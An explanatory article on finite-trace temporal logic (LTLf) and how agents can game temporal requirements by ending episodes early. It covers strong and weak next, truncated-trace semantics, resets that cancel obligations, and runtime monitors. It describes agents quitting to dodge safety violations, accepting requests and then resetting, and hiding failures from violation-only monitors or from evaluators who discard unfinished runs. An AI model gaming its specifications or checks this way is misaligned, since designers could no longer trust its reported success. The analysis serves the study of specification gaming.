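# Ending an Episode Early to Satisfy Temporal Logic Requirements on Finite Traces

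## What are traces, episodes and temporal requirements?

Linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) is a formal language for stating requirements on activities that end, such as a robot's plan, a business process or a learning agent's attempt at a task. An LTLf formula is true or false of the steps that took place. Suppose a designer requires a warehouse robot to stay out of a forbidden zone at every step, and the robot ends its run on the second step by driving into a stairwell. The robot satisfied the requirement because it was outside the zone at both steps. It was also less likely to violate the requirement than a robot that worked a full shift, since each further step would have been another chance to enter the zone. In an early-termination exploit like this one, an agent ends its run sooner than the designer intended because the shorter run earns a better verdict or a higher reward.

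The exploit is a case of specification gaming, which *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022) describes as behaviour that scores high on a user's reward function without matching the user's intention. The paper uses temporal logic to try to avoid this problem. Formulas are more exact than most hand-made rewards, but the robot in the stairwell exploited its formula while satisfying it exactly.

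### Traces and operators

A trace is the sequence of steps an agent and its environment went through, each labelled with the facts true at that step. The facts come from a list that the designer fixes beforehand. For the robot the list might hold *zone* (the robot is in the forbidden zone), *loaded* and *delivered*. A trace of four steps could then read

{loaded}, {loaded}, {loaded, zone}, {delivered}

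and a fact missing from a label is false at that step. The labels are all a formula has to go on, a point that Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, makes in setting up an audit of agents trained on temporal formulas. If *stairwell* is not on the list, driving into the stairwell leaves no mark on the trace except that the trace stops.

Formulas combine facts with the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), and with operators that look along the trace. Number the steps from 0 to *last*. The usual definitions, which De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, set out in 2013, fix what each operator means at a step i:

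- X p ("next") is true if there is a step i+1 and p holds at it. This is the strong form of next; a weak form differs only at the last step, where it is true.
- F p ("eventually") is true if p holds at some step from i to *last*.
- G p ("always") is true if p holds at every step from i to *last*.
- p U q ("until") is true if q holds at some step j from i to *last*, and p holds at every step from i up to, but not including, j.

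A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. The future includes the present step, so F p is true at any step where p is true. On the four-step trace above, F delivered is true, G ¬zone is false because the third label contains zone, and loaded U delivered is true because the robot carries its load at every step before the delivery. G p ("always p") is true exactly when F ¬p ("eventually not p") is false.

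"Until" is stricter than the English word, because p U q requires q to happen. Patrizi's lecture slides, *Linear Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, give the rule that a robot must have permission before it enters a restricted area. The obvious formula, ¬inArea U permission, is false for a robot that never gets permission and never enters, although that robot has not broken the rule. Patrizi therefore writes (¬inArea U permission) ∨ G ¬inArea.

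None of these definitions specifies how long a trace should be. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes LTLf traces as "finite, but length-unbounded", and a trace can be a single step. A designer can add a minimum length to a formula, for example by nesting strong nexts, but G ¬zone doesn't include one.

### Safety, reach and response

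"The robot never enters the forbidden zone", written G ¬zone, is a safety requirement because every violation shows in some finite stretch of the trace. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, describe a violation as a "bad thing" that happens at an identifiable point and cannot be undone. Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith (2018), in *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures*, call the trace up to that point a bad prefix, meaning that the formula stays false however the trace continues. Satisfaction cannot be confirmed while the run continues, because a robot that has stayed out of the zone for forty-nine steps may still enter it at the fiftieth.

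"The robot delivers the parcel at some point" is a reach requirement, F delivered. Every satisfaction, rather than every violation, shows in a finite stretch of the run, which Camacho and colleagues call a good prefix. Once the parcel has arrived, no later step can undo the satisfaction, and until then the requirement is open. The formula loaded U delivered is also a reach requirement, but it can fail early if the robot drops its load on the way. Alpern and Schneider split such formulas into a safety part (the load never leaves the robot before delivery) and a liveness part (the delivery happens). They proved that every property of infinite runs can be split this way.

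An example of a response requirement, from Patrizi's slides, is "every coffee request is followed by a coffee", written G(request → F coffee). While the run can continue, no finite part of it settles whether the requirement holds, because the coffee for an open request may still come, and a new request may be made after all earlier ones have been met. An open request leaves an obligation, which is something that must still happen in later steps for the requirement to be satisfied.

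There is also a cheap way to satisfy a response requirement, which is for nobody to ask. Bacchiani works through a small case on FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. The formula is

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

so it joins a reach, a safety and a response requirement: get to the goal, stay out of the holes, and if you ever touch the *act* square, visit the *reset* square afterwards. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves without falling in. One touches *act* and then goes to *reset*; the other never goes near *act*. Both satisfy the formula, and the verdict alone does not distinguish them. Nobody ends a run early in this example, but the resemblance to the stairwell is close. The robot in the stairwell satisfies G ¬zone for want of further steps, much as the second path satisfies the response clause for want of a request.

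Textbooks often call both reach and response requirements "liveness" requirements. De Giacomo and Vardi use the label for F p but remark that it does not quite fit, since mathematicians usually reserve it for properties that no finite run can settle. Every requirement on a finite trace is settled by the time the trace ends.

### From infinite traces to finite episodes

Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed temporal logic for proving programs correct, adapting it from a fragment of an existing tense logic, a logic of statements about past and future. He had in mind operating systems and other programs that run continuously, for which "halting is rather an abnormal situation". His main example of correctness was a response requirement that the system grant every request that arrives. For systems with finitely many states, he assumed for simplicity that none of them halts,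 so he considered only infinite runs.

Infinite traces can also represent programs that halt. Alpern and Schneider turn a terminating run into an infinite one by repeating its final state forever. Lamport (2025) still does this in *A Science of Concurrent Programs* because he finds it simpler, and he uses "halting" for every way a program can stop, whether it has finished its job or crashed.

Under this convention, the robot in the stairwell stays there forever, so it never enters the zone and G ¬zone is true. Ending early can therefore satisfy a safety requirement even when traces are infinite, and specialists in program verification have long known a version of this problem. Lamport points out that a safety formula allows a program to halt at any point, and that a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties, the exceptions being those that its first state already violates.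 His answer is to add a liveness requirement that a program fails if it halts too soon.

Researchers on planning and learning had their own reasons to move to finite traces. In *Reactive Synthesis, Planning and Reinforcement Learning in Linear Temporal Logic*, De Giacomo (2021) argues that an agent's tasks have to end, because an agent with an endless task would be stuck with it forever, and there would be little point in giving it a model of the world and of the task to reason with. *Time to Reason* (2026) likewise finds finite traces the more natural description in planning and in process mining, the analysis of business processes from their records. Bacchiani chooses LTLf because the agents in the study learn in episodes, each run from a reset to an ending, and the episodes stop at a fixed step. However, *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025),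 which trains agents to follow temporal instructions, defines the formulas on infinite traces, as Pnueli did.

The same formula can mean different things on finite and infinite traces. On an infinite trace, G F p means that p holds infinitely often, which is a natural requirement for a patrol. On a finite trace, it means only that p holds at the last step. No steps follow the last one, so p must hold there for F p to be true, and if it does, F p is also true at every earlier step. An agent could therefore ignore p until the last step and still satisfy the formula. De Giacomo and Vardi remarked in 2013 that AI researchers quite often used temporal formulas to state properties of finite traces but had hardly discussed such differences.

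### Decision processes, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from trial and reward. The standard model of the agent's world is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward rule and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the states that may come next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Bacchiani's version adds a distribution over starting states, a horizon H (the number of steps after which the episode stops) and a labelling function, which attaches to each state the facts true in it. An episode's trace is the sequence of its states' labels.

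A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which assigns a probability to each available action in each state. If the horizon is fixed, the policy may also depend on the number of steps left. For example, it may make sense for a robot to start a long job with forty steps left but not with three.

The reward is a number the agent receives after each step, according to a rule that the designer writes. The designer might give a reward of 1 for a delivery, −1 for entering the zone and a small negative reward for every step to discourage delay.

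The return is the sum of an episode's rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 does the weighting:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes two steps after the first counts as 0.81. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum stays finite even when the run never ends. In an episode of fixed maximum length, the sum is finite even without discounting, so Bacchiani sets γ = 1. Learning means searching for a policy with the highest possible expected return, averaged over the randomness in the environment and the policy.

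A formula is either true or false of a whole trace, whereas a return adds up rewards step by step, so a gain at one step can offset a loss at another. A designer can link the two by giving a reward of 1 at the end of each episode whose trace satisfies the formula and no reward otherwise. Without discounting, the expected return then equals the probability of satisfying the formula. Without such a link, a trace with a high return may violate the formula, and ending an episode early can improve the two measures for different reasons. It helps satisfy G ¬zone because the agent cannot violate the formula at a step that never takes place. It raises the return when the remaining rewards would have added up to less than zero. An agent that dies early to avoid a per-step penalty is therefore weak evidence about agents that learn from formulas, and the same caution applies in reverse.

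### The warehouse robot

The robot in the opening example works under these rules:

- An episode lasts at most 50 steps. If the robot is still at work at step 50, the time limit cuts the episode off (a truncation).
- The robot starts outside the forbidden zone. Each working step carries a 2% chance of entering it, whatever happened at earlier steps. Entering the zone does not stop the robot.
- A delivery takes 10 working steps. Afterwards the robot goes on working.
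- The robot can step into a stairwell at any time, which ends the episode at once (a termination). The stairwell does not count as forbidden, and stepping into it carries no risk of entering the zone.

The robot cannot stand idle, because every step it spends on the warehouse floor is a working step. The stairwell is therefore the only counterpart here to Lamport's program that does nothing.

"Always outside the zone" is the safety requirement G ¬zone, and "eventually delivered" is the reach requirement F delivered. The designer may impose either alone or both together as G ¬zone ∧ F delivered. Roboticists call the joint form a reach-avoid specification. *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* gives it explicit time bounds, requiring the robot to reach the goal within H steps and avoid every obstacle at all steps from 0 to H. The trajectory in that paper runs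 through all of those steps. In the warehouse, 50 is only the maximum length, and the robot can end the trace at any shorter length by using the stairwell.

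## How does a finite-trace logic judge a trace that has ended?

Whether a trace satisfies an LTLf formula depends only on the steps that took place, so anything still undecided at the last step must be decided there. How it is decided depends mostly on the operator "next", which has two forms on finite traces. At the last step, one form is always false and the other is always true, regardless of the formula they apply to.

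### The clauses of LTLf

De Giacomo and Vardi define truth in five clauses, one each for facts, ¬, ∧, X and U. A fact is true at a step if the step's label contains it, ¬ and ∧ work as in ordinary logic, and X and U have the meanings given earlier. For any formula φ, F φ is short for true U φ, and G φ is short for ¬F ¬φ. *Last* is short for ¬X true. X true holds exactly when there is a next step, so *Last* is true only at the final step.

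The end of the trace affects a formula's truth only through X, which needs a next step, and U, whose right-hand side must become true no later than *last*. F φ therefore requires φ to become true by *last*. G φ is equivalent to ¬F ¬φ, so it is false only if φ fails at some step up to *last*. This helps the agent, because a failure that would have come one step later doesn't count.

F p and G p are equivalent on a trace of a single step. Li, Zhang and colleagues show in *LTLf Satisfiability Checking* that on such a trace X φ is false for every φ and φ U ψ reduces to ψ, so F p and G p both reduce to p. The same holds at the last step of any longer trace, because these operators depend only on the current and later steps.

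### Why "next" splits in two

On an infinite trace, ¬X p ("it is not the case that p holds next") and X ¬p ("next, p does not hold") mean the same thing, because every step has exactly one next step. At the last step of a finite trace, X p and X ¬p are both false because no next step exists. So ¬X p is true there, while X ¬p is false.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, attribute the split between strong and weak next to two rules that most people would want to keep. X φ should guarantee that a next step exists and that φ holds there, and negating a formula should flip its truth value. Anyone who keeps both rules must give up the equivalence of ¬X φ and X ¬φ, and needs a second operator to express what ¬X ¬φ now means. That operator is weak next, and Xw φ is true if φ holds at the next step or if there is no next step. The strong form,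 X, goes back to Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck, who first extended the logic to finite traces.

Li and colleagues give an extreme case of the difference: no trace satisfies X false, but every one-step trace satisfies Xw false.

A rule from Patrizi's slides shows what hangs on the choice. Every time the robot opens a door, it must close it at the next step:

G(open → X close)

Suppose the trace is {open}, {close}, {open}. The implication holds at step 0 because the robot opens the door and then closes it at step 1. It holds trivially at step 1 because the robot opens nothing. At step 2 the robot opens the door again and the trace ends, so X close is false, which makes both the implication and the whole formula false. With Xw close instead, the implication would also hold at step 2 and the formula would be true. The weak form therefore lets a robot avoid closing a door by ending its run right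 after opening it.

The strong form is still not the safer default. DECLARE, a language for describing business processes by constraints on their tasks, has a pattern under which task b may never come directly after task a. With the strong next, it reads G(a → X ¬b). On an infinite trace, this formula means what the pattern's designers intended. On a finite trace, it also forbids a as the last task, because X ¬b requires another task to follow. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali found in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* that the pattern's informal description, repeated throughout the DECLARE literature, does not account for this. They repaired the pattern by replacing the strong next with the weak one. They print an equivalence sign where Patrizi's slides have the implication used here. The implication fits the verbal rule better, since the equivalence would also force b to follow every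 task other than a. They checked eighteen standard patterns by comparing finite traces with infinite ones padded by an "end" event, and only this pattern's meaning changed.

A prohibition on what comes next usually needs weak next, and a duty to do something next usually needs strong next. The DECLARE error made a requirement too strict about where a trace may end. Using weak next in a duty is the opposite error, and it lets the agent satisfy the duty by ending the episode instead of acting. This error is harder to notice because the formula still rejects every run in which the agent continues without doing its duty.

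### How the last step settles "always" and "eventually"

Designers who never write "next" still depend on the split, because "always" and "eventually" both contain a hidden next. "Eventually φ" means that φ holds now or that "eventually φ" holds at the next step:

F φ ≡ φ ∨ X F φ

The next here is strong, since a promise about the future is worth nothing without a future step. The corresponding rule for "always" follows from G φ = ¬F ¬φ. Bauer and colleagues derive it by unfolding the inner F and pushing the negation inwards:

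G φ ≡ ¬(¬φ ∨ X F ¬φ) ≡ φ ∧ ¬X F ¬φ ≡ φ ∧ Xw G φ

The negation turns the strong next into a weak one, so "always φ" means that φ holds now and that, if there is a next step, "always φ" holds there too.

Take a three-step run in which the warehouse robot neither enters the zone nor delivers anything. At step 0, the safety requirement G ¬zone splits into ¬zone, which is true, and Xw G ¬zone, which passes the requirement on to step 1. The same happens at step 1. At step 2, Xw G ¬zone remains again, but the weak next Xw is true when there is no next step, so the requirement is satisfied. The reach requirement F delivered is also passed from step to step, as X F delivered. It is still unmet at step 2, and it fails there because the strong next X is false when there is no next step.

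Patrizi's slides describe an automaton that does this bookkeeping as it reads a trace one label at a time. Its states are formulas that the rest of the trace must satisfy. When it reads the last label, it replaces every pending strong next with "false" and every pending weak next with "true". In the response requirement G(request → F coffee), the outer "always" adds a weak next, and each unanswered request adds a strong one. The verdict is therefore true if every request has been answered when the trace ends, since only the weak next is pending, and false otherwise.

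Some formulas that infinite traces can satisfy are false on every finite trace. G(X true) means that there is always another step. It is trivially true on an infinite trace, but no finite trace satisfies it, because X true is false at the last step. Li and colleagues make the same point with G(X a), which an infinite trace satisfies if a holds at every step. No finite trace can satisfy G(X a), though finite traces can satisfy G(Xw a). A designer therefore cannot use LTLf to forbid stopping altogether, though a formula can require a minimum number of steps or put conditions on the last step.

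Unfolding also explains why G F p, the patrol formula, requires only that p hold at the last step. At that step, F p unfolds to p ∨ X F p, and X F p is false. F G p, which on an infinite trace means that p always holds from some point on, reduces to the same condition on a finite trace.

Two response requirements that feed each other fare worse. De Giacomo and colleagues consider

F a ∧ G(a → F b) ∧ G(b → F a) ∧ G(¬a ∨ ¬b)

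where a and b might be visits to two checkpoints in different places. Each visit to one calls for a later visit to the other. An infinite trace can satisfy this by alternating for ever. On a finite trace, whichever visit comes last leaves an obligation behind, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Without the first conjunct, F a, finite traces can satisfy the remainder, but only if the robot visits neither checkpoint.

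### Complete traces, cut-off traces and three views

Suppose the time limit stops the warehouse robot at step 50, before it has delivered. F delivered is false on this trace, but the robot might have delivered at step 51. If the robot had instead ended the run in the stairwell, there would be no step 51. *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths* (Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, 2003) separates these cases. A path through a model is maximal, or complete, if it goes on forever or if its last state has no successor. A truncated path, which this report calls a cut-off trace, is finite but may have had a continuation that nobody observed. Eisner and colleagues argue that the ordinary finite-trace semantics was designed for complete paths and is insufficient for cut-off ones.

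Eisner and colleagues studied cut-off traces from hardware testing, where a simulation of a chip stops when the test stops, although the chip could have gone on. A tester may want the simulation to run long enough for the chip to meet every obligation, or may want to excuse an unmet obligation if the test was too short. They argue that the formula should describe the chip, however the tester checks it, so they don't rewrite it with strong operators for one kind of test and weak ones for the other. Instead, they offer three views of the same formula, which differ only when the trace leaves doubt about whether the formula holds. Doubtful cases count as true under the weak view and false under the strong view. The neutral view is the ordinary finite-trace semantics.

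| Requirement and trace | Weak view | Neutral view | Strong view |
|---|---|---|---|
| F p, and p held at some step | true | true | true |
| F p, and p held at no step | true | false | false |
| G q, and q held at every step | true | true | false |
| G q, and q failed at some step | false | false | false |

The neutral view agrees with the strong view on F p and with the weak view on G q. Eisner and colleagues justify this by the evidence a finite trace can contain. A finite trace can prove F p, so it is reasonable to require proof. It can never prove G q for a run that might have continued, so the neutral view requires only that the trace contain no violation.

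Under the weak and strong views, evaluation can continue past the end of the trace into an empty trace, which has no steps. The empty trace satisfies every formula weakly and no formula strongly. On a one-step trace, X φ evaluates φ on this empty remainder, so X φ is true under the weak view and false under the strong view. X and Xw are equivalent within each view, since both act as a weak next under the weak view and as a strong next under the strong view. Negation switches between the views, so ¬φ holds weakly exactly when φ does not hold strongly.

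The weak and strong views each give every finite trace the same verdict on the response requirement G(request → F answer). Under the weak view, every finite trace satisfies F answer, so none can violate the requirement. Under the strong view, no finite trace satisfies a formula that begins with G. Under the neutral view, the verdict depends on whether the last request received its answer.

Two theorems relate the views. According to the first, a trace that satisfies a formula strongly also satisfies it neutrally, and a trace that satisfies it neutrally also satisfies it weakly. The second, the prefix and extension theorem, bears directly on early endings:

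- A trace satisfies φ weakly if and only if every prefix of it does.
- A trace satisfies φ strongly if and only if every extension of it does.

Under the weak view, cutting a passing trace short never makes it fail, and cutting a failing trace short may make it pass by removing the part that violated the requirement. Under the strong view, cutting a failing trace short can't make it pass, because if the shorter trace passed, the longer one would have passed too.

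Neither guarantee holds under the neutral view. On the trace {request}, {coffee}, {request}, the formula G(request → F coffee) is false after one step, true after two, and false again after three. Whether ending early helps satisfy the requirement therefore depends on the formula and on when the episode ends.

The weak view would be the worst choice for the warehouse, because the robot could satisfy G ¬zone ∧ F delivered by driving into the stairwell immediately, without delivering anything. Under the strong view, ending early would not help the robot, but no behaviour could satisfy G ¬zone, so careful and careless robots would get the same verdict.

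The theorem compares a trace with its own prefixes, but driving into a stairwell adds a step that the uncut trace would not have contained. The comparison still holds only if this added step violates no requirement. In the warehouse it violates none, because the stairwell is outside the forbidden zone.

The weak view also has logical oddities. On a one-step trace, X X p and its negation both hold weakly, and neither holds strongly. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) point out in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, a longer version of their paper, that the empty trace satisfies "false" under the weak view and fails to satisfy "true" under the strong one. The ordinary semantics avoids this by not defining satisfaction on the empty trace.

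Eisner and Fisman, in *Temporal Logic Made Practical*, recommend the neutral view for a test that runs until the tester can confirm the correct output. They recommend the weak view for a test that may stop at any moment for reasons unrelated to the chip, because a request still waiting for its grant would otherwise count as an error. They see little direct use for the strong view, under which most formulas fail on every finite trace, and keep it mainly as the counterpart needed for negation in the weak view.

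This advice assumes that the system under test doesn't decide when the test ends, which suits chips better than agents. The assumption is reasonable for a time limit at step 50, as long as the robot cannot bring the limit forward. But a robot that chooses when to end the episode can stop while a requirement is still pending, and the weak view won't count that as a violation.

### Resets that cancel obligations

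A hardware reset returns a circuit to its starting state, usually while some requests are still pending. Eisner and colleagues describe it as truncating the path and "canceling future obligations". The circuit must have behaved correctly up to the reset, but it doesn't have to answer the pending requests afterwards.

They express this with an operator that Eisner and Fisman write as RESET. The formula φ RESET b is true of a trace if φ is true of the whole trace, or if b is true at some step and the part of the trace before that step satisfies φ under the weak view, which cancels the obligations.

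Eisner and Fisman show the effect by comparing it with a more obvious attempt. Suppose that p must always lead to q exactly three steps later. On their example trace p holds only at step 1, q never holds, and the reset signal *rst* comes only at step 2. A designer might first try

(p → XXX q) W rst

where W is the weak until: the left side must hold at every step before the reset, or for ever if no reset comes. This formula is false of the trace. The implication has to hold at step 1, and it requires q at step 4, two steps after the reset. By contrast,

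G(p → XXX q) RESET rst

is true. The trace before the reset consists of steps 0 and 1, and the obligation for step 4 lies beyond its end, where the weak view lets it lapse.

The abort semantics of the specification language Sugar 2.0 is stricter than the reset semantics, because it requires the steps before the reset to have some continuation that satisfies the formula. The two semantics give different results when a system takes on an obligation that it could never have met. Eisner and colleagues use the example G(p → F(r ∧ ¬r)), which requires that whenever p holds, r must eventually be both true and false at the same step. If p holds at step 5 and the reset comes at step 6, the formula passes under the reset semantics and fails under the abort semantics.

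Checking a model against formulas with the reset operator is PSPACE-complete, as it is for ordinary temporal logic. Under the stricter abort semantics, the computation required grows with the nesting depth of the operator, and no fixed tower of exponentials bounds it. PSL and SVA, two industrial standards for specifying hardware, adopted a semantics equivalent to reset.

Excusing requirements that are still pending at a reset does little harm when someone else controls the circuit's reset. An agent that controlled its own reset might accept a request that it would not or could not fulfill, then reset, and no violation would be recorded.

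### Verdicts that can stay undecided

The neutral, weak and strong views all give a verdict of "true" or "false". This is poorly suited to runtime monitoring, in which a program watches a running system and updates its verdict after every step. A verdict of "true" for G ¬zone at step 10 becomes wrong if the system enters the zone at step 11. Bauer and colleagues object that every two-valued semantics has to decide such cases prematurely.

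Their three-valued logic, LTL3, which dates from Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's *Monitoring of real-time properties*, has a third verdict for them. The verdict on the steps seen so far is

- true, if every infinite continuation satisfies the formula;
- false, if no infinite continuation satisfies it;
- undecided, written "?", in all other cases.

G ¬zone can thus become false but never true, F delivered can become true but never false, and G(request → F answer) can never become either. Response requirements like this last one are common in practice, so a monitor that can never decide them is of little use.

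Bauer and colleagues therefore split the "undecided" verdict in two. Their four-valued logic, RV-LTL, keeps LTL3's definite verdicts. Where the LTL3 verdict is "undecided", the RV-LTL verdict is "possibly true" if the formula holds on the steps so far under ordinary finite-trace semantics, and "possibly false" if it doesn't.

| Requirement and steps so far | LTLf | LTL3 | RV-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
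| G ¬zone, zone not entered | true | undecided | possibly true |
| G ¬zone, zone entered | false | false | false |
| F delivered, no delivery yet | false | undecided | possibly false |
| F delivered, parcel delivered | true | true | true |
| G(request → F answer), no request open | true | undecided | possibly true |
| G(request → F answer), a request open | false | undecided | possibly false |

In these rows, removing "possibly" from the RV-LTL verdicts gives the LTLf verdicts. Bauer and colleagues note this correspondence in a two-page abstract with the same title as their paper. They then add a rule that if every continuation would lead to the same answer, the monitor should output that answer at once. This rule breaks the correspondence in a few cases. For example, at the last observed step, `X true` is false in LTLf because there is no next step, but true in RV-LTL because a next step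 is certain to come.

LTL3's "undecided" resembles the doubt that leads the weak view to accept a trace, but the two can differ because LTL3 considers how the trace could continue, while the weak view checks only whether the steps so far contain a violation. For example, the formula F G p ∧ F G ¬p requires p to become permanently true and also permanently false. No infinite trace satisfies it, so the LTL3 verdict is "false" before the system takes a step. Under the weak view, the formula is true of every finite trace, because both of its conjuncts begin with F and any formula that begins with F is true under that view.

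Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024), in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, criticise the claim by LTL3's inventors that the logic cannot be defined inductively. An inductive definition computes the verdict on a compound formula from the verdicts on its parts. LTL3's three verdicts alone are not enough for this. Before the first observation, "zone" and "not zone" are both undecided, yet "zone or not zone" is true. "Loaded" and "zone" are also both undecided, but so is "loaded or zone". A rule for "or" that used only these verdicts would have to give the same result in both cases.

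Amjad and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each formula two sets of traces, those that suffice to establish it and those that suffice to refute it. They build the sets for compound formulas from the sets for their parts, and they checked the definitions and proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They conclude from this construction that LTL3 is only a different presentation of the ordinary logic of infinite traces, and that "?" is better understood as the absence of a truth value than as a third truth value.

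LTL3 defines its verdicts using infinite continuations, but a run that ended when the robot fell down a stairwell has none. If the monitor's verdict on G ¬zone was "undecided" when the robot fell, no later step will resolve it, and whoever needs a pass or a fail must supply a rule. If every undecided verdict counts as a pass, a robot that stops at once passes F delivered, which is the main weakness of the weak view. If every undecided verdict counts as a fail, no robot can ever pass G ¬zone, as under the strong view. A third rule is to drop the "possibly" from the four-valued verdict. The fallen robot then passes G ¬zone, as it does under LTLf.

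## For which requirements does ending early raise the chance of success?

Suppose an agent maximises the probability that its trace satisfies a formula under ordinary finite-trace semantics, and can end the episode after any step without adding a violation. The agent does best by ending the episode at the first step where the trace so far satisfies the formula, because success is then certain and continuing can't improve on it. Before that step, continuing can't be worse than ending, which would guarantee failure. For a safety requirement, the agent therefore ends the episode at the first step, unless it starts in violation. For a reach requirement, it ends the episode when it reaches the goal, and for a response requirement, it does so at the first step with no open request.

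### Safety requirements

Let hₖ be the probability that the agent violates a safety requirement at step k, given that it has not violated it before. The probability that it still satisfies the requirement after n steps is

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

No factor is greater than 1, so the product never rises with n, and it falls at every step that carries some risk. The warehouse robot's risk is 2% per working step. If it works to the limit, it satisfies G ¬zone with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. If it steps into the stairwell at its first move, the probability is 1. With a risk of 0.1% per step, the robot would reach 0.95 by working to the limit and would still do better by leaving. If the risk were zero, leaving would not raise the probability.

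The risk doesn't have to be constant, or independent from step to step. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, prove a bound for language-model agents that must respect a safety constraint, such as asking the user before deleting any email, over a long history of tasks. If the risk at each safety-critical opportunity is at least ε, whatever happened before, the probability of a violation within n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.02 and n = 50 this gives 0.64, the complement of the robot's 0.36. The bound tends to 1 as n grows, so an agent that meets enough of these opportunities will almost surely violate the constraint. Steps at which the agent cannot break the constraint don't count towards n.

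Shen and colleagues also note that a positive risk at every step does not by itself make eventual failure almost certain. If the robot's risk started at 2% and halved with each step, the risks would add up to 4%, so the robot could work forever and have at least a 96% chance of never entering the zone. Leaving at the first move would still be better, but it would raise the chance of success by at most four percentage points.

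The same arithmetic applies to planners that require a minimum probability of safety. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022), which covers agents that cannot observe their state directly, notes that the probability of staying safe up to a horizon decays as the horizon grows, so a fixed threshold becomes harder to meet. With a threshold of 90%, the warehouse robot could work for five steps (0.904) but not six (0.886), and a delivery takes ten. The paper avoids this by applying the threshold to each factor in the product of probabilities.

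### Reach and response requirements

For a reach requirement such as F delivered, by contrast, the probability of satisfaction never falls as the number of steps grows, because no later step can undo a delivery. Ending early therefore never raises the chance of satisfying a pure reach requirement. Ending before the delivery makes the requirement fail, and ending afterwards makes no difference.

For G ¬zone ∧ F delivered, the probability of success is 0 if the robot works fewer than ten steps and 0.98ⁿ if it works n ≥ 10 steps. It is highest at n = 10.

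| What the robot does | G ¬zone | F delivered | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the stairwell at the first move | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Works ten steps, then takes the stairwell | 0.82 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Works to the limit | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |

Adding "eventually delivered" thus delays the robot's departure by ten steps and gets the designer one delivery. Whether leaving then counts as an exploit depends on what the designer wanted. The robot has finished the job if the designer wanted only one parcel delivered, although the designer would presumably have preferred another exit, but it has skipped forty steps if the designer wanted a full shift.

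A formula that required four deliveries would keep the robot at work for forty steps and lower the best achievable probability of success to 0.98⁴⁰, about 0.45. Any work the formula requires exposes the robot to risk, so a designer who wants more work has to accept a lower probability of success. Once the robot enters the zone, the joint formula is false whatever follows, so delivering the parcel can no longer raise the probability of success.

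With a response requirement such as G(request → F coffee), an agent that chooses when to end the episode can wait until no request is pending, whereas a time limit may end the episode while someone is still waiting. If nobody has made a request at the first step, the agent can end the episode there with certain success and get the same verdict as if it had served a hundred coffees.

### Finishing and quitting get the same verdict

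The formula G ¬zone is true of both a full shift without a violation and a single move into the stairwell, because *zone* does not appear in the labels of either trace. LTLf can identify the final step of a trace, but not why the run stopped there. If a robot that switched itself off after completing its job and a robot that crashed left identical labels, no LTLf formula could distinguish their traces.

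*Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* reports an experiment in which the satisfaction rate did not show whether the agent succeeded. The experiment uses ColourBomb, a grid on which the agent has to reach a goal cell and avoid bombs, and both kinds of cell end the episode. The researchers trained Decision Transformers, networks that learn to act by modelling recorded runs, and added a term to the training objective that favours satisfying G ¬bomb. The agent satisfied the formula in every run whether this term had a weight of 0.6 or 0.8, but it never reached the goal at 0.6 and always reached it at 0.8.

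Trajectory Transformers, a related design, did worse on both measures. At their best setting, they satisfied G ¬bomb in 49.9% of runs and reached the goal in 2.7%. With the formula G ¬bomb ∧ F goal, the best satisfaction rate was 4.7%, the same as the share of runs that reached the goal. Many of these runs avoided the bombs and then ran out of time, so the results are not evidence of quitting. They do show that an agent can satisfy a safety formula in every run without ever reaching the goal.

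### Ways of escaping "eventually"

Under the neutral view, quitting doesn't satisfy an unmet "eventually" (F), because F requires its condition to hold at some point in finite time. G and related operators "hold unless violated within finite time", as Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues write in *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026). An agent can still escape an "eventually" requirement in several ways.

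The simplest is a verdict under the weak view, which accepts F delivered even if the robot takes the stairwell at its first move.

A monitor that reports only violations has the same effect, even if nobody chose the weak view. Eisner and colleagues give the example of a monitor that runs alongside a hardware test and checks for errors in the bus protocol, the rules by which components exchange data. It sets no requirement for how long the test should be. Such a monitor can report that a robot has entered the zone, but it can never report a violation of F delivered. The monitor works as intended, but it is a mistake to treat the absence of a reported violation as a pass.

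Ending early can also remove failed runs from the statistics. Suppose an evaluator discards every run that ended before a delivery as incomplete, and reports the share of the remaining runs that satisfied G ¬zone ∧ F delivered. About 18 in 100 robots enter the zone during their first ten steps. If each of them takes the stairwell before delivering, the evaluator discards all 18 runs, and the reported success rate rises from 82% to 100%. Quitting then hides the safety violation as well as the missing delivery. Counting only finished runs is sound if practically every run finishes. *Probabilistic Synthesis and Verification for LTL on Finite Traces*, by Aminof, Cooper and colleagues, lists this method among the reasonable ways of obtaining finite traces, but only for processes that reach a final state with probability 1.

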